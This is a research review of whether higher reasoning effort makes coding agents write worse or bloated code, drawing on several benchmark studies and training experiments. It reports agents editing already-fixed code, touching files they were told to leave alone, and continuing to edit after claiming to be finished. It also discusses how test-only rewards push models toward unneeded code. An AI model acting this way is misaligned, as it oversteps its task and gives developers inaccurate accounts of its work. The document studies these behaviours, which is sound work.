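Even with these doubts about the absolute numbers, the differences between models are large. Gemini 3.7 Flash left an average of 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34. The harness mattered much less. On the same tasks, three of the models had an average necessity precision of 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI. Neither study shows whether higher effort adds unneeded code, because Goel and colleagues did not vary the effort level and Zhu and colleagues ran their reasoning models only at the highest effort available.

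## Does raising the effort make the code worse?

Raising the effort makes a coding agent do more work, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it generally makes the code worse. Extra reasoning is associated with more complicated code in some models and smaller edits in others.

Developers tend to raise the effort when a task looks hard, and hard tasks need more code anyway, so their experience can't settle whether higher effort makes the code worse. A fair test runs the same model on the same task and changes only the effort level, or turns reasoning on and off. Several research groups have now done this, but they measured different things, and an agent can take twice as many steps without adding any code to the final result.

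### Reasons to expect either result

Raising the effort could plausibly make the code worse, because a model that reasons for longer can identify more ways the code might fail and may add a check or fallback for each.

It is about as plausible that low effort, rather than high effort, produces the longer patches. A small patch often takes more thought than a large one, because the model has to work out exactly which line is wrong. A model that hasn't worked it out can still pass the tests by rewriting the whole function or putting guards around it.

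Anthropic's published advice offers some support for both sides. In it, Hallie says that higher effort generally doesn't inflate simple tasks, and gives the example of a debugging plan with three hypotheses. If the first check finds the bug, Claude revises the plan and skips the other two. On this account, the effort level limits how much work the model will do, and an easy task still ends early.

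But Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) calls the max level "more prone to overthinking" and warns of runaway token use on long tasks. It recommends the level just below, xhigh (extra high), for most coding. An Anthropic tutorial lists signs of too much effort: responses get wordier without getting better, the scope grows past what the user asked for, or the model reaches a correct answer, keeps checking and then abandons it. The tutorial suggests turning the effort down to see whether the problem goes away.

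These statements can all be true if the problem occurs mostly at the highest effort level. Still, expanding scope is one of developers' main complaints, and the vendor itself names high effort as a possible cause. Neither the two guides nor Hallie's article includes measurements of this problem.

### The same bug, with and without reasoning

The planted-bug experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on routine code. In it, 19 models tried to repair the same 400 short functions both with and without reasoning. The table shows both results for ten of those models under the plain prompt. Excess edit distance measures how much more the model changed than the known fix did, and added complexity measures the extra branches and loops.

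| Model | Excess edit distance, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Added complexity, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
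| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 1.56 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 (off = minimal) | 0.397 | 0.438 | 2.88 | 3.83 |

These averages cover whichever functions each version repaired. For a stricter comparison, Zhu and colleagues also looked at selected models using only the functions that both versions repaired. Reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of these models, though Opus 4.7 was a narrow exception. Reasoning had more mixed effects on complexity, which fell for Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 but rose substantially for GPT-5.5.

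Across all 19 pairs, excess edit distance was lower with reasoning for 11 models and higher for eight. Added complexity also split 11 to eight, but the two groups weren't made up of the same models. A split this even could easily occur by chance.

All three OpenAI models in the table added more complexity when they reasoned. GPT-5.5 was unusual because its edits stayed the same size but contained more branches and loops, which raised its added complexity by 29%. GPT-5.4 did worse on every measure with reasoning. Its excess edits grew by about a fifth and its added complexity by almost half, and it repaired 72.3% of functions, down from 77.0% without reasoning. Developers who mostly used GPT-5.4 would have had good reason to blame reasoning for bloated code, while those who mostly used Opus 4.6 would have seen the reverse.

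The direction of the effect can also change with the wording of the prompt. When GPT-5.4 was asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, the reasoning version made smaller edits than the non-reasoning version (0.226 against 0.285). With DeepSeek V3.2, the reasoning version made slightly larger edits. If one clause in the prompt can reverse the effect, over-editing is probably not a built-in consequence of reasoning.

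Many of these differences are small and come from one attempt per function, and Zhu and colleagues don't give error margins. A few very elaborate repairs could also move the complexity averages. The comparison covers only two settings per model, with the reasoning versions at the highest effort available, so it can't show what happens between medium and high. For the Claude models, the highest effort meant an allowance of 10,000 thinking tokens for a function of about ten lines. The models also had no repository to explore and no tests to run, so the experiment leaves out much of what the effort setting controls in a coding agent.

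### When the right patch is empty

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in whole repositories with the benchmark FixedBench. They took 200 random issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each repository, and then gave the agent the original bug report as if it were still unresolved. Because the bug was already fixed, the correct response was to leave the code unchanged.

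Stale reports like these are common in real projects. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research that found up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates.

The grading excludes changes to tests, comments and documentation, and counts any other change to the code as a failure. This avoids arguments about how large a good patch should be, but a harmless extra check counts as much as a rewritten module.

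Five models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly in their vendors' harnesses. The conditions were favourable because the fix was the latest commit in the repository's history and the agents could run the test suite straight away. They still made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone 65.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 60.5%.

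Those rates depended partly on how easy it was to see that the bug was gone. When the researchers removed the history and made the agent set up its own environment, abstention fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When they instead added a test that confirmed the fix, abstention rose to 72.7% and 70.0%.

To find out what the successful runs had in common, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the logs of Sonnet 4.6's tool calls:

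| What the agent did | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the repository's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the bug, or tried to, before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognized that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In about a quarter of the runs with code edits, the agent had recognized that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. In 87.1% of the runs with edits, the agent changed code unrelated to the reported issue. In 47.1%, it made a change that had no real effect, although GPT-5.4 applied that label more readily than the human annotators did. Agents that left the code unchanged were more likely to add a test, so a developer who counts every extra test as over-engineering might penalize the better runs.

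This evidence seems to favor raising the effort, since agents that checked first were more likely to leave the code alone and vendors say that higher effort leads to more checking. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels, its abstention rate rose from 61.5% at low to 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high.

The rate rises at every step, but by only 4.3 percentage points in total, and each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect (p = 0.083), but their test could hardly have found one. With only four effort levels, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.083, even when the rate rises at every step.

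A better reason to doubt the trend is that the main experiment also used GPT-5.4 mini at extra-high effort with the same plain prompt, and the rate there was 60.5%, below even the low-effort result in the sweep. Two runs under what seem to be the same conditions differed by 5.3 points, more than the whole difference between low and extra-high effort. For comparison, one change to the prompt's wording raised this model's abstention rate by 28 points.

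The sweep doesn't support the idea that high effort causes needless edits. If anything, they were slightly less common at high effort. But the sweep covers only one small model and records whether the agent edited the code, not how much. An agent could edit less often at high effort and still write more code each time.

Abstention isn't always the right choice, either. In another test, the code already contained an incorrect fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the bug was still there. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. These issues were harder, since GPT-5 nano had failed on all of them, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, both models left broken code alone at least as often as they left correct code alone. Even a clear rise in abstention at higher effort therefore wouldn't prove that a model had become better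 at distinguishing correct code from broken code.

### Ten requests to refactor

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten chances to stop, compared with one in FixedBench. It started with Java programs that were already in good shape: 50 textbook algorithms of 13 to 229 lines and ten highly graded student projects. It then asked agents to refactor each program, which means improving its structure without changing what it does.

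Jiang and colleagues tested five models at high effort: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Another language model played a novice developer who asked for more refactoring on every turn but could not say what to change, where or why. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns (15%).

The first turn was usually worthwhile. Cognitive complexity, estimated technical debt and the number of "code smells" (patterns that often point to poor design) all fell sharply after it, then barely moved for the remaining nine turns. Meanwhile, coupling, the extent to which classes depend on one another, kept rising.

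Jiang and colleagues measured the needless editing with six signals. These are the results for the 50 algorithms:

| Signal | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Churn before stopping | Lines changed before the first turn without an edit, relative to the original program | From 8.2 times (Sonnet 4.6) to 31 times (GPT-5.4) |
| Churn after stopping | Lines changed after that turn, on the same scale | From none (GPT-5.4, which never stopped) to 6.7 times (Opus 4.8) |
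| Editing despite a claim to be finished | Share of turns with such a claim in which the agent edited anyway | From 4% (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini) to 36% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Rollback | Classes or methods that the agent added and later deleted, per program | From 1.5 (GPT-5.5) to 13 (GPT-5.4) |
| Reimplementation | Classes or methods that the agent deleted and later restored, per program | 0.02 for both Claude models, 1.32 for GPT-5.4 mini |
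| Recurrence | Share of edits to code that the agent had already changed | From 3.7% (Opus 4.8) to about 25% (the GPT models) |

No model did well on every measure. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after an average of about three turns, but it changed the most code after stopping because it resumed editing when the requests continued. On the student projects, whose programs were much larger to begin with, churn before stopping was between about half and nine-tenths of the original code.

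The programs also grew. Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes and methods to each algorithm and deleted seven. GPT-5.5 moved code into a new function or class eight times per algorithm and merged one back into the surrounding code only 0.3 times. This is over-engineering in the narrow sense. Unlike most of the other results, it concerns structure that stays in the program.

One of the signals is less reliable than it looks. Jiang and colleagues detected claims of being finished by searching the agent's reasoning and replies for certain phrases. The search flagged roughly 600 turns, and in 430 of them the agent had made no edit. The paper counts the other 170 or so as detector errors in its accuracy figures, but as contradictions by the agent in its results. In some of these turns, the agent may have made a last edit and then reasonably written that the code needed nothing more.

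A larger objection is that the simulated developer asked for every one of these edits. The agents failed to refuse pointless work that the developer kept requesting, which differs from the usual complaint that coding agents do work nobody asked for. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is a worst case and call the setup semi-adversarial.

The main experiment ran every model at the same effort level, so it can't show what effort does. A smaller experiment varied the effort by having GPT-5.5 refactor a Java binary search at five levels, from no reasoning to extra high, with ten runs at each. The model made substantial edits at every level, and there was more rollback and reimplementation at higher effort.

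This is the most direct evidence for the developers' suspicion. With more effort, the model more often removed things it had added and put back things it had removed. But the evidence comes from one model and one small program, and the paper reports the size of the effect only in a supplement. The two signals also measure reversals better than bloat. If the agent adds a method and later deletes it, that counts as rollback, even though the method is gone from the final program. An agent that added the same method and kept it would score better but leave more code behind.

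Jiang and colleagues conclude from the sweep only that too little reasoning doesn't explain the behaviour. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that a high-effort agent writes a worse program after a single, ordinary request.

### More work for the same score

The cost of extra effort is much easier to demonstrate. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at all five of its effort levels on two tasks that involved building a program from a written specification. One program was the core of a business-management system, where a one-cent accounting error counts as a failure. The other was the geometry engine for a 2D drawing program. Other tasks in the benchmark involve reviving software that no longer runs.

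| Effort | Business core: turns | Cost | Drawing engine: turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | $1.00 | 65 | $6.95 |
| Medium | 18 | $1.85 | 64 | $8.09 |
| High | 20 | $2.71 | 46 | $7.09 |
| Extra high | 30 | $4.37 | 101 | $13.36 |
| Max | 31 | $4.79 | 121 | $15.93 |

Opus 5 got full marks on both tasks at every effort level. On the business core, max effort cost almost five times as much as low effort and took seven times as long. The pattern was less regular on the drawing engine, where the high-effort run needed the fewest turns.

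Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter. A task on which the model already gets full marks can't show any improvement in accuracy. They had chosen the drawing engine because the model scored 29 out of 31 on it at every effort level, which seemed to leave some room for improvement. But the two missing points turned out to come from bugs in their grading program, so the model was already getting full marks on this task too.

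Scores on routine work are usually near their ceiling too. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a similar rise in average cost, from about $0.12 per run at low effort to $0.56 at max, on five tasks. Agents solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. Neither study's scores show whether the more expensive runs produced longer or messier code.

Some of the extra work at higher effort involves changing files. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted agents' logged actions into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. On 110 fixed Python tasks, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions at low effort and 54.4 at extra high. More than half of the extra actions were spent exploring the repository and reading files. The share of actions that changed files fell from 19.9% to 15.4%, but the number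 of file changes rose by a third or more because the agent took so many more actions overall.

The agent also checked its work much more often at higher effort. It inspected the state of the repository after its last edit, for example by listing everything it had changed, in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra high. These checks could keep patches small if the agent uses them to find and remove leftovers. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a related shift within the reasoning itself. As effort rises, agents can devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more to retrieving information, checking results and recovering from errors.

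The rise in file changes doesn't necessarily mean that patches got larger. Each correction to the same line counts as a separate change, and so does a temporary script for reproducing a bug. The automatic sorting was also least reliable for file changes, where its labels for the kind of change matched those of a panel of six language models only 69% of the time.

Badertdinov and Golubev report that the extra actions were not concentrated in unproductive repetition, since the agent did slightly less after its last productive step at extra-high effort than at low effort. But they count any successful change to a non-test file as productive, so tidying three neighbouring functions after finishing the fix would also count.

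### When more effort pays off

Higher effort can help on open-ended research tasks. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had to improve a procedure for training an AI model. Low-effort agents mostly adjusted budgets, logging and optimization settings, while high-effort agents changed the training objective or replaced the learning method.

The average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 at the lowest effort level to 0.196 at the highest. The benchmark paper attributes the gain to agents attempting more ambitious changes, not to executing the same changes better.

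This is almost the opposite of a routine request, because nobody knows beforehand what a good patch should contain. Still, the result shows that effort can affect what an agent tries to do as well as how carefully it does it. Greater ambition helps on a research problem, but if an agent showed it when asked to correct an off-by-one error, the result would look very much like the behaviour developers complain about. The benchmark contains no such requests, so it can't show whether effort has the same effect on them.

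Lower effort can create extra work when the first attempt falls short. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares Opus 4.7 at high and extra-high effort. Five of 18 runs were perfect on the first try at high effort, compared with 16 of 18 at extra high. The number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to three. The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42, so the main benefit was that a person had to step in less often. With a shortened prompt, the extra effort didn't improve the share of perfect first attempts.

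The developer has to request and review another round of edits for each correction. So even if a lower effort level produces a smaller first patch, the developer may not have less code to read in total. The study didn't count lines of code, so this is only a possibility.

The obvious next experiment is to run one model at every effort level on routine tasks and apply Goel and colleagues' block-by-block removal test to the resulting patches. The researchers would need to hide each repository's history, because *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents working on SWE-Bench Pro at higher effort more often found the developer's own fix there. A copied fix is as small as the reference patch, so high effort could appear to make agents more restrained when it had only made them better at finding the answer.

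## Why does extra reasoning turn into extra work and extra code?

Extra reasoning leads agents to develop alternatives that they then discard and to recheck things they have already established. Both effects are well measured, but the link to extra code is weaker. In controlled experiments, agents reasoned several times as much without writing wider patches, and they also strayed outside the task after no more reasoning than usual. The best-supported explanation for the extra code is that training rewards passing tests and does not penalize unnecessary edits, although the direct evidence comes from fairly small open models.

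### Changing one sentence of the request

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) kept each coding task fixed and changed only the user's wording. In one task, a shop's discount function returns the amount of the discount instead of the reduced price. The baseline prompt describes the bug, names the one file the agent may edit, gives the test command and tells the agent to stop when the tests pass. Most of the main alternative prompts add a sentence or two to the baseline.

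The experiment used 24 small tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, with 18 versions of the prompt for each. Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2, attempted the tasks. Some runs used Claude Code and others used Pi, a much lighter harness. With replications, there were 4,644 valid runs. To succeed, an agent had to pass hidden tests as well as the ones it could run. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and thresholds in advance and held back eight tasks to recheck the main results.

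To find out what the extra reasoning contained, the researchers had a language model label 2,801 reasoning traces without telling it which prompt had produced each one. All the traces came from open-weight models because Sonnet 5's reasoning wasn't available.

Both researchers work at PointFive, which sells tools for cutting cloud costs, so their employer has a commercial interest in finding waste. Their paper also proposes an automatic controller for agents' spending. In their favour, they published their code and data and reported which early findings did not hold on the reserved tasks.

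| Added instruction | Reasoning, relative to the baseline prompt | What the extra reasoning contained | Effect on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare several approaches | 2.4 to 7.4 times | About three plans developed and then discarded | No consistent widening |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | More text, but no additional functional steps | No consistent widening |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times | Repeated checks of settled facts | No consistent widening |
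| Clean up anything adjacent | 3.1 and 4.3 times (two models) | Not reported | Wider patches, with some edits outside the permitted files |
| Ask no questions and do whatever is necessary | No change on the reserved tasks | Not applicable | Some edits outside the permitted files |

### Discarded plans and repeated checks

The first instruction asked the agent to develop several distinct approaches and compare them before implementing the best one. In a typical run, the agent considered three or four more approaches than usual, developed about three of them and then discarded them. It never implemented two approaches. In one trace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started designing a counter around a Go data structure for concurrent programs, listed its drawbacks and dropped it.

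Telling agents to compare approaches didn't help. They succeeded in 95.2% of runs with this instruction and 96.5% without it. Of the 39 matched pairs of runs with different outcomes, 26 succeeded only without the instruction. However, very few of the tasks involved a real design decision, so comparing approaches might still help when the architecture matters.

The discarded plans mostly added reasoning, not tool calls or code edits. Runs with one unused plan cost about 1.9 times as much as runs with none, but the median number of tool calls rose only from seven to eight, and the number of code edits didn't change. On the easiest tasks, however, the instruction made edits outside the permitted files two and a half to three times as common. Such edits were originally rare, so the increase is more a warning sign than an explanation for bloated patches.

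Telling agents to think very deeply made their traces about 2.2 times as long, but the judge found no increase in hypotheses, verification or claims grounded in the code, and at most slightly more evidence-gathering. Tool use hardly changed either. Weinberger and Hozez caution that this describes only the visible text, since a model may do useful computation that doesn't appear in its trace.

Demands for certainty, by contrast, led to more actions. Agents made nearly two more tool calls after the visible tests had passed and rechecked about one more fact that was already settled. In the most extreme loop, Kimi-K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times.

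The study's most striking number also concerns repeated checking. The judge graded each run by how much redundant verification it contained:

| Redundant verification | Runs | Median cost, relative to runs with none | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Level 3 or higher | 213 | 18.3 | 15 |

Success rates were about the same at every level. The researchers assigned prompts, not levels of checking, so the table shows only an association and doesn't establish that redundant checking multiplies the cost by 18. The cost increase at the last step is also suspiciously large, at almost eightfold, while tool calls rise by two-thirds.

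The harness may account for much of that jump. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as Pi, and about half of its tool calls ran tests. If most of the worst runs came from Claude Code, the table partly reflects its higher cost. The effect of the certainty prompt is a safer guide, and it was usually modest. The exception was Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, where the prompt increased output tokens about fourfold (uncertainty range 1.4 to 8.6 times).

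Large multiples can also be misleading for efficient models. Kimi K3 used 16.6 times as much reasoning when asked to compare approaches, the largest multiple of any model. But it normally reasoned so little on these tasks that its median waste was 625 tokens, compared with 1,606 for the previous generation.

Users can cause overthinking by accident, too. When the prompt wrongly suggested that the problem was in the test files, agents used about 2.6 times as much reasoning and deliberated 4.2 times as long before their first edit. Bug reports often include a guess about the cause, so wrong guesses may be a common source of overthinking on routine work.

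### Reasoning and scope can change separately

Patches consistently grew only when the prompt's language expanded the task's scope. One such prompt told the agent to "feel free to clean up anything adjacent that could be improved". It increased both the reasoning and the size of the patches, as expected from an invitation to make more edits.

On the reserved tasks, the instruction to ask no questions and "do whatever is necessary" had no effect on the amount of reasoning, but agents still edited files they had been told to leave alone. The cleanup and no-questions prompts led to such edits in 5 to 8% of runs, compared with almost none under the other prompts. So the amount of reasoning and the scope of the patch can each increase without the other.

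In a follow-up experiment, Sonnet 5 edited only the permitted files in all 162 of its runs, even when invited to clean up. This check covers only which files it edited, so the model could still have rewritten more of those files than it needed to.

These experiments changed the prompt, and a high effort setting may produce a different mix of extra reasoning. The tasks were also small and left so little room for improvement that more reasoning could hardly have raised the success rate. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked six older models to think more deeply about coding tasks the models had failed, which did leave room for improvement. The extra steps sometimes fixed a failure, but the benefit depended on the model and didn't grow steadily with the length of the reasoning.

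### Unneeded code arrives with the fix

A plausible theory is that unneeded code is left over from debugging. An agent inserts a print statement or a temporary check while looking for a bug, then doesn't remove it. If so, longer investigations would leave more unneeded code.

Goel and colleagues tested the theory by tracing each block in their agents' patches to the step that wrote it. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at that step, and a second model agreed with 84% of a sample of the labels. These are the results for the code blocks on SWE-bench Verified:

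| What the agent was doing | Unneeded blocks | Share of all unneeded blocks | Share of the blocks from such steps that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 3,315 | 83% | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 438 | 11% | 29% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 120 | 3% | 40% |
| Reproducing the bug | 33 | 1% | 30% |
| Reverting earlier changes | 79 | 2% | 53% |

Agents wrote 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, or about 4%, during debugging steps. The pattern was similar on the longer DeepSWE tasks, where 72% of the unneeded blocks came from fix steps and 22% from revisions. Agents almost always removed their temporary scripts and print statements. They had presented most of the unneeded code as part of the solution.

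The method slightly favours this result because it credits each block to the last step that touched it. A check that began as an experiment and later became part of the fix therefore counts as fix code. Still, such cases would have to be very common for the debris theory to hold.

Repeated checking after the fix doesn't account for much of the code either. In 62% of the runs where an agent's own tests all passed at some point, the agent kept editing. Goel and colleagues compared the final patches from these runs with the versions from when the tests first passed, and found only 150 more code blocks, an increase of about 2%. The later edits usually affected only tests, documentation or configuration, or cancelled each other out.

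This evidence separates extra work from extra code, two complaints that developers tend to combine. By the time an agent is wasting time and money on rerunning tests, it has usually written nearly all of its unneeded code. Reasoning could still be a cause of that code, because an agent could reason its way to a pointless guard before it writes the fix, and the guard would then appear in the table as part of that fix.

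### Which bugs lead to rewrites?

Another clue is that some kinds of planted bug in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues led to much larger edits than others. Excess edit distance again means the amount a model changed beyond the known fix.

| Planted bug | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted slice boundary | 87.4% | 0.353 | 1.25 |
| Wrong list index | 78.0% | 0.244 | 1.14 |
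| Reversed sort order | 70.9% | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Wrong comparison operator | 79.9% | 0.210 | 0.78 |
| Inverted condition | 77.8% | 0.207 | 1.46 |
| Altered edge-case guard | 79.1% | 0.205 | 0.94 |

Difficulty doesn't explain the ranking, because the bug ranked first is the one models repaired most often. However, the slice figure may rest on few distinct functions, since only three of the 400 original tasks contain a slice bug. The researchers did use an expanded set for this analysis, with five variants of each task.

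Zhu and colleagues propose that these bugs are ambiguous. A wrong index may be a simple slip, but it can also look like a sign that the function doesn't handle short lists. A model that reads it the second way adds a length check and perhaps a fallback. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would keep the bug the same and vary how clearly the prompt identifies the mistake.

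The types of excess code fit the theory fairly well. Added checks start to appear in much smaller repairs than complete rewrites do. Among repairs only slightly larger than the known fix, with an excess of up to 0.1, 14% contained added checks and 2% contained a rewrite. Among repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more, added checks and rewrites each appeared in about 67%.

In one repair task, GPT-5.5 only had to correct a guard so that it accepted numeric strings. It added JSON parsing, handling for lists and single values, checks for infinite numbers, and new plot labels, which looks like excessive caution. In another, DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a short calculation that counted fruit with explicit dictionaries and loops. It appears to have solved the problem again from scratch.

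These behaviours may well have different causes. More reasoning might encourage added checks but prevent rewrites, which would help explain its mixed effects on edit size. This is only a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't compare the categories with reasoning on and off.

The mix of added checks and rewrites also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 added defensive checks especially often. When its repairs are excluded, the share of large repairs with added checks falls from 64% to 53%, and the share with rewrites rises from 63% to 70%.

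### When extra code costs nothing

The most common training explanation is that if a developer rewards a model for passing tests and ignores the size of the patch, the model has an incentive to add any extra code that might help.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model has fixed a bug and has a 90% chance of passing the hidden tests. Adding a three-line guard for an unusual input that the tests might include would raise the chance to 91%. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the guard raises the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.91. Training therefore favours adding it, and would favour a thirty-line guard just as much if it raised the chance equally.

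Now suppose that each added line carries a cost. The change in expected reward is

$$\Delta R = \Delta p - c\,n$$

where Δp is the increase in the chance of passing, n is the number of added lines and c is the cost per line. With Δp = 0.01 and n = 3, the guard is worth adding only if c is below about 0.0033. At 0.005 per line it costs 0.015, and training pushes the model to leave it out.

The same arithmetic suggests how the effort setting could affect the code, since some developers teach effort levels through a penalty per token. Suppose the guard takes 25 tokens, and the penalty per token is 0.001 at low effort and 0.0001 at high effort. The total penalty for the guard is then 0.025 at low effort, which is more than the gain from including it, but only 0.0025 at high effort. A model trained this way would learn to skip the guard at low effort and add it at high effort. Nobody has shown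 that this happens in a commercial model.

The guard barely helps on a truly routine task, because the model would have passed without it, so a reward based only on tests neither encourages nor discourages it. In a popular training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt at an easy problem passes, they all score the same, and training doesn't teach the model to prefer the smaller patch. The model could pick up defensive habits on hard problems and then carry them over to easy ones. This is speculation, but it would explain why developers notice the habit on simple requests.

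### Before and after training

Two research groups have measured how much models edit code before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5-Coder models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They counted how often a repair passed its tests and how often it passed without changing more lines than the known fix. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of passing repairs that were minimal.

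| Model and language | Repairs that passed, before → after | Passed with a minimal edit | Minimal share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

After training, the models passed more tests in all four cases, but a smaller share of their passing repairs was minimal. Nearly all of the smaller model's additional Python successes came with oversized edits, although its result looks flat in the middle column. Only about one in eight of the larger model's passing Verilog repairs was minimal after training.

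In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer and larger Qwen models. They trained each model to fix programs with a single faulty line, then tested it on problems it hadn't seen. They measured edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, to see how often the models would leave the code alone.

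| Model | Repairs that passed, before → after | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Precision and abstention fell for all three models. The paper also says that test-only training teaches a model to edit more, but the evidence for that is mixed. During training, the 4B model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. On the unseen problems, however, the two smaller models edited somewhat fewer lines after training than before, and their edits were less accurate.

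Training also made the models less likely to break correct programs, even though they changed those programs more often. The 9B model, for example, broke 11.4% of them after training, down from 18.7%.

Zhan and colleagues' experiment shows that more test-only training can make over-editing worse, but it doesn't establish their claim that the test-only reward is the root cause. Qwen's developers had already trained all three models before the experiment began, and at least half of the lines each model edited at the start were unnecessary.

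Stronger support comes from experiments that changed the reward but kept the same training problems. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded precise edits as well as passing tests, the 27B model's precision rose to 79.2%, and its pass rate was slightly higher than with the test-only reward. Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast with a 4B Qwen model, whose excess edit distance was 0.189 when they rewarded only correctness and 0.050 when they also penalized excess edits. Their comparison didn't include an untrained model, so it can't show whether the correctness reward increased over-editing or merely failed to reduce it.

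When Zhan and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same problem, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 for the two models they checked. This counts against the toy calculation, which assumes that additional code makes passing slightly more likely. It doesn't prove that individual guards are useless, because a model that hasn't understood the bug probably makes large changes and fails anyway. But a general tendency for longer patches to pass can't explain why the reward failed to discourage them in this experiment.

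None of these experiments involved a leading commercial model or varied the effort setting. They support the incentive explanation as one cause of over-editing, but they don't show how much of the over-editing in Claude or GPT it explains.

### Training on code that always needs a change

A second explanation is that models rarely train on tasks where the right response is to leave the code unchanged. Repair exercises usually start with a program that fails its tests, so a model that changes nothing earns no reward. This could explain why agents in FixedBench so often edited code whose bug was already fixed.

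A lack of practice on correct code can't fully explain the bias towards editing. Zhan and colleagues trained models only on broken programs, and the models became less willing to leave correct programs alone, which fits that explanation. But when the researchers added the reward for precision, still using the same kind of broken programs, abstention rose to between 46% and 52%. The reward therefore appears to matter at least as much as practice on correct code.

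Both explanations can still be right. Zhan and colleagues report that mixing correct programs into the training also made repairs more precise. Across the models they compared, those that made more precise edits also left correct code alone more often, with a correlation of 0.87. Over-editing broken code and editing correct code may therefore be the same tendency.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running at high effort, had the best of these abstention rates, but it left only 48.0% of the correct programs unchanged. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left 22.1%. However, the test asked the models to fix each program, which implies that something was wrong with it. Some of the edits may come from accepting that premise more than from a habit learned from training data.

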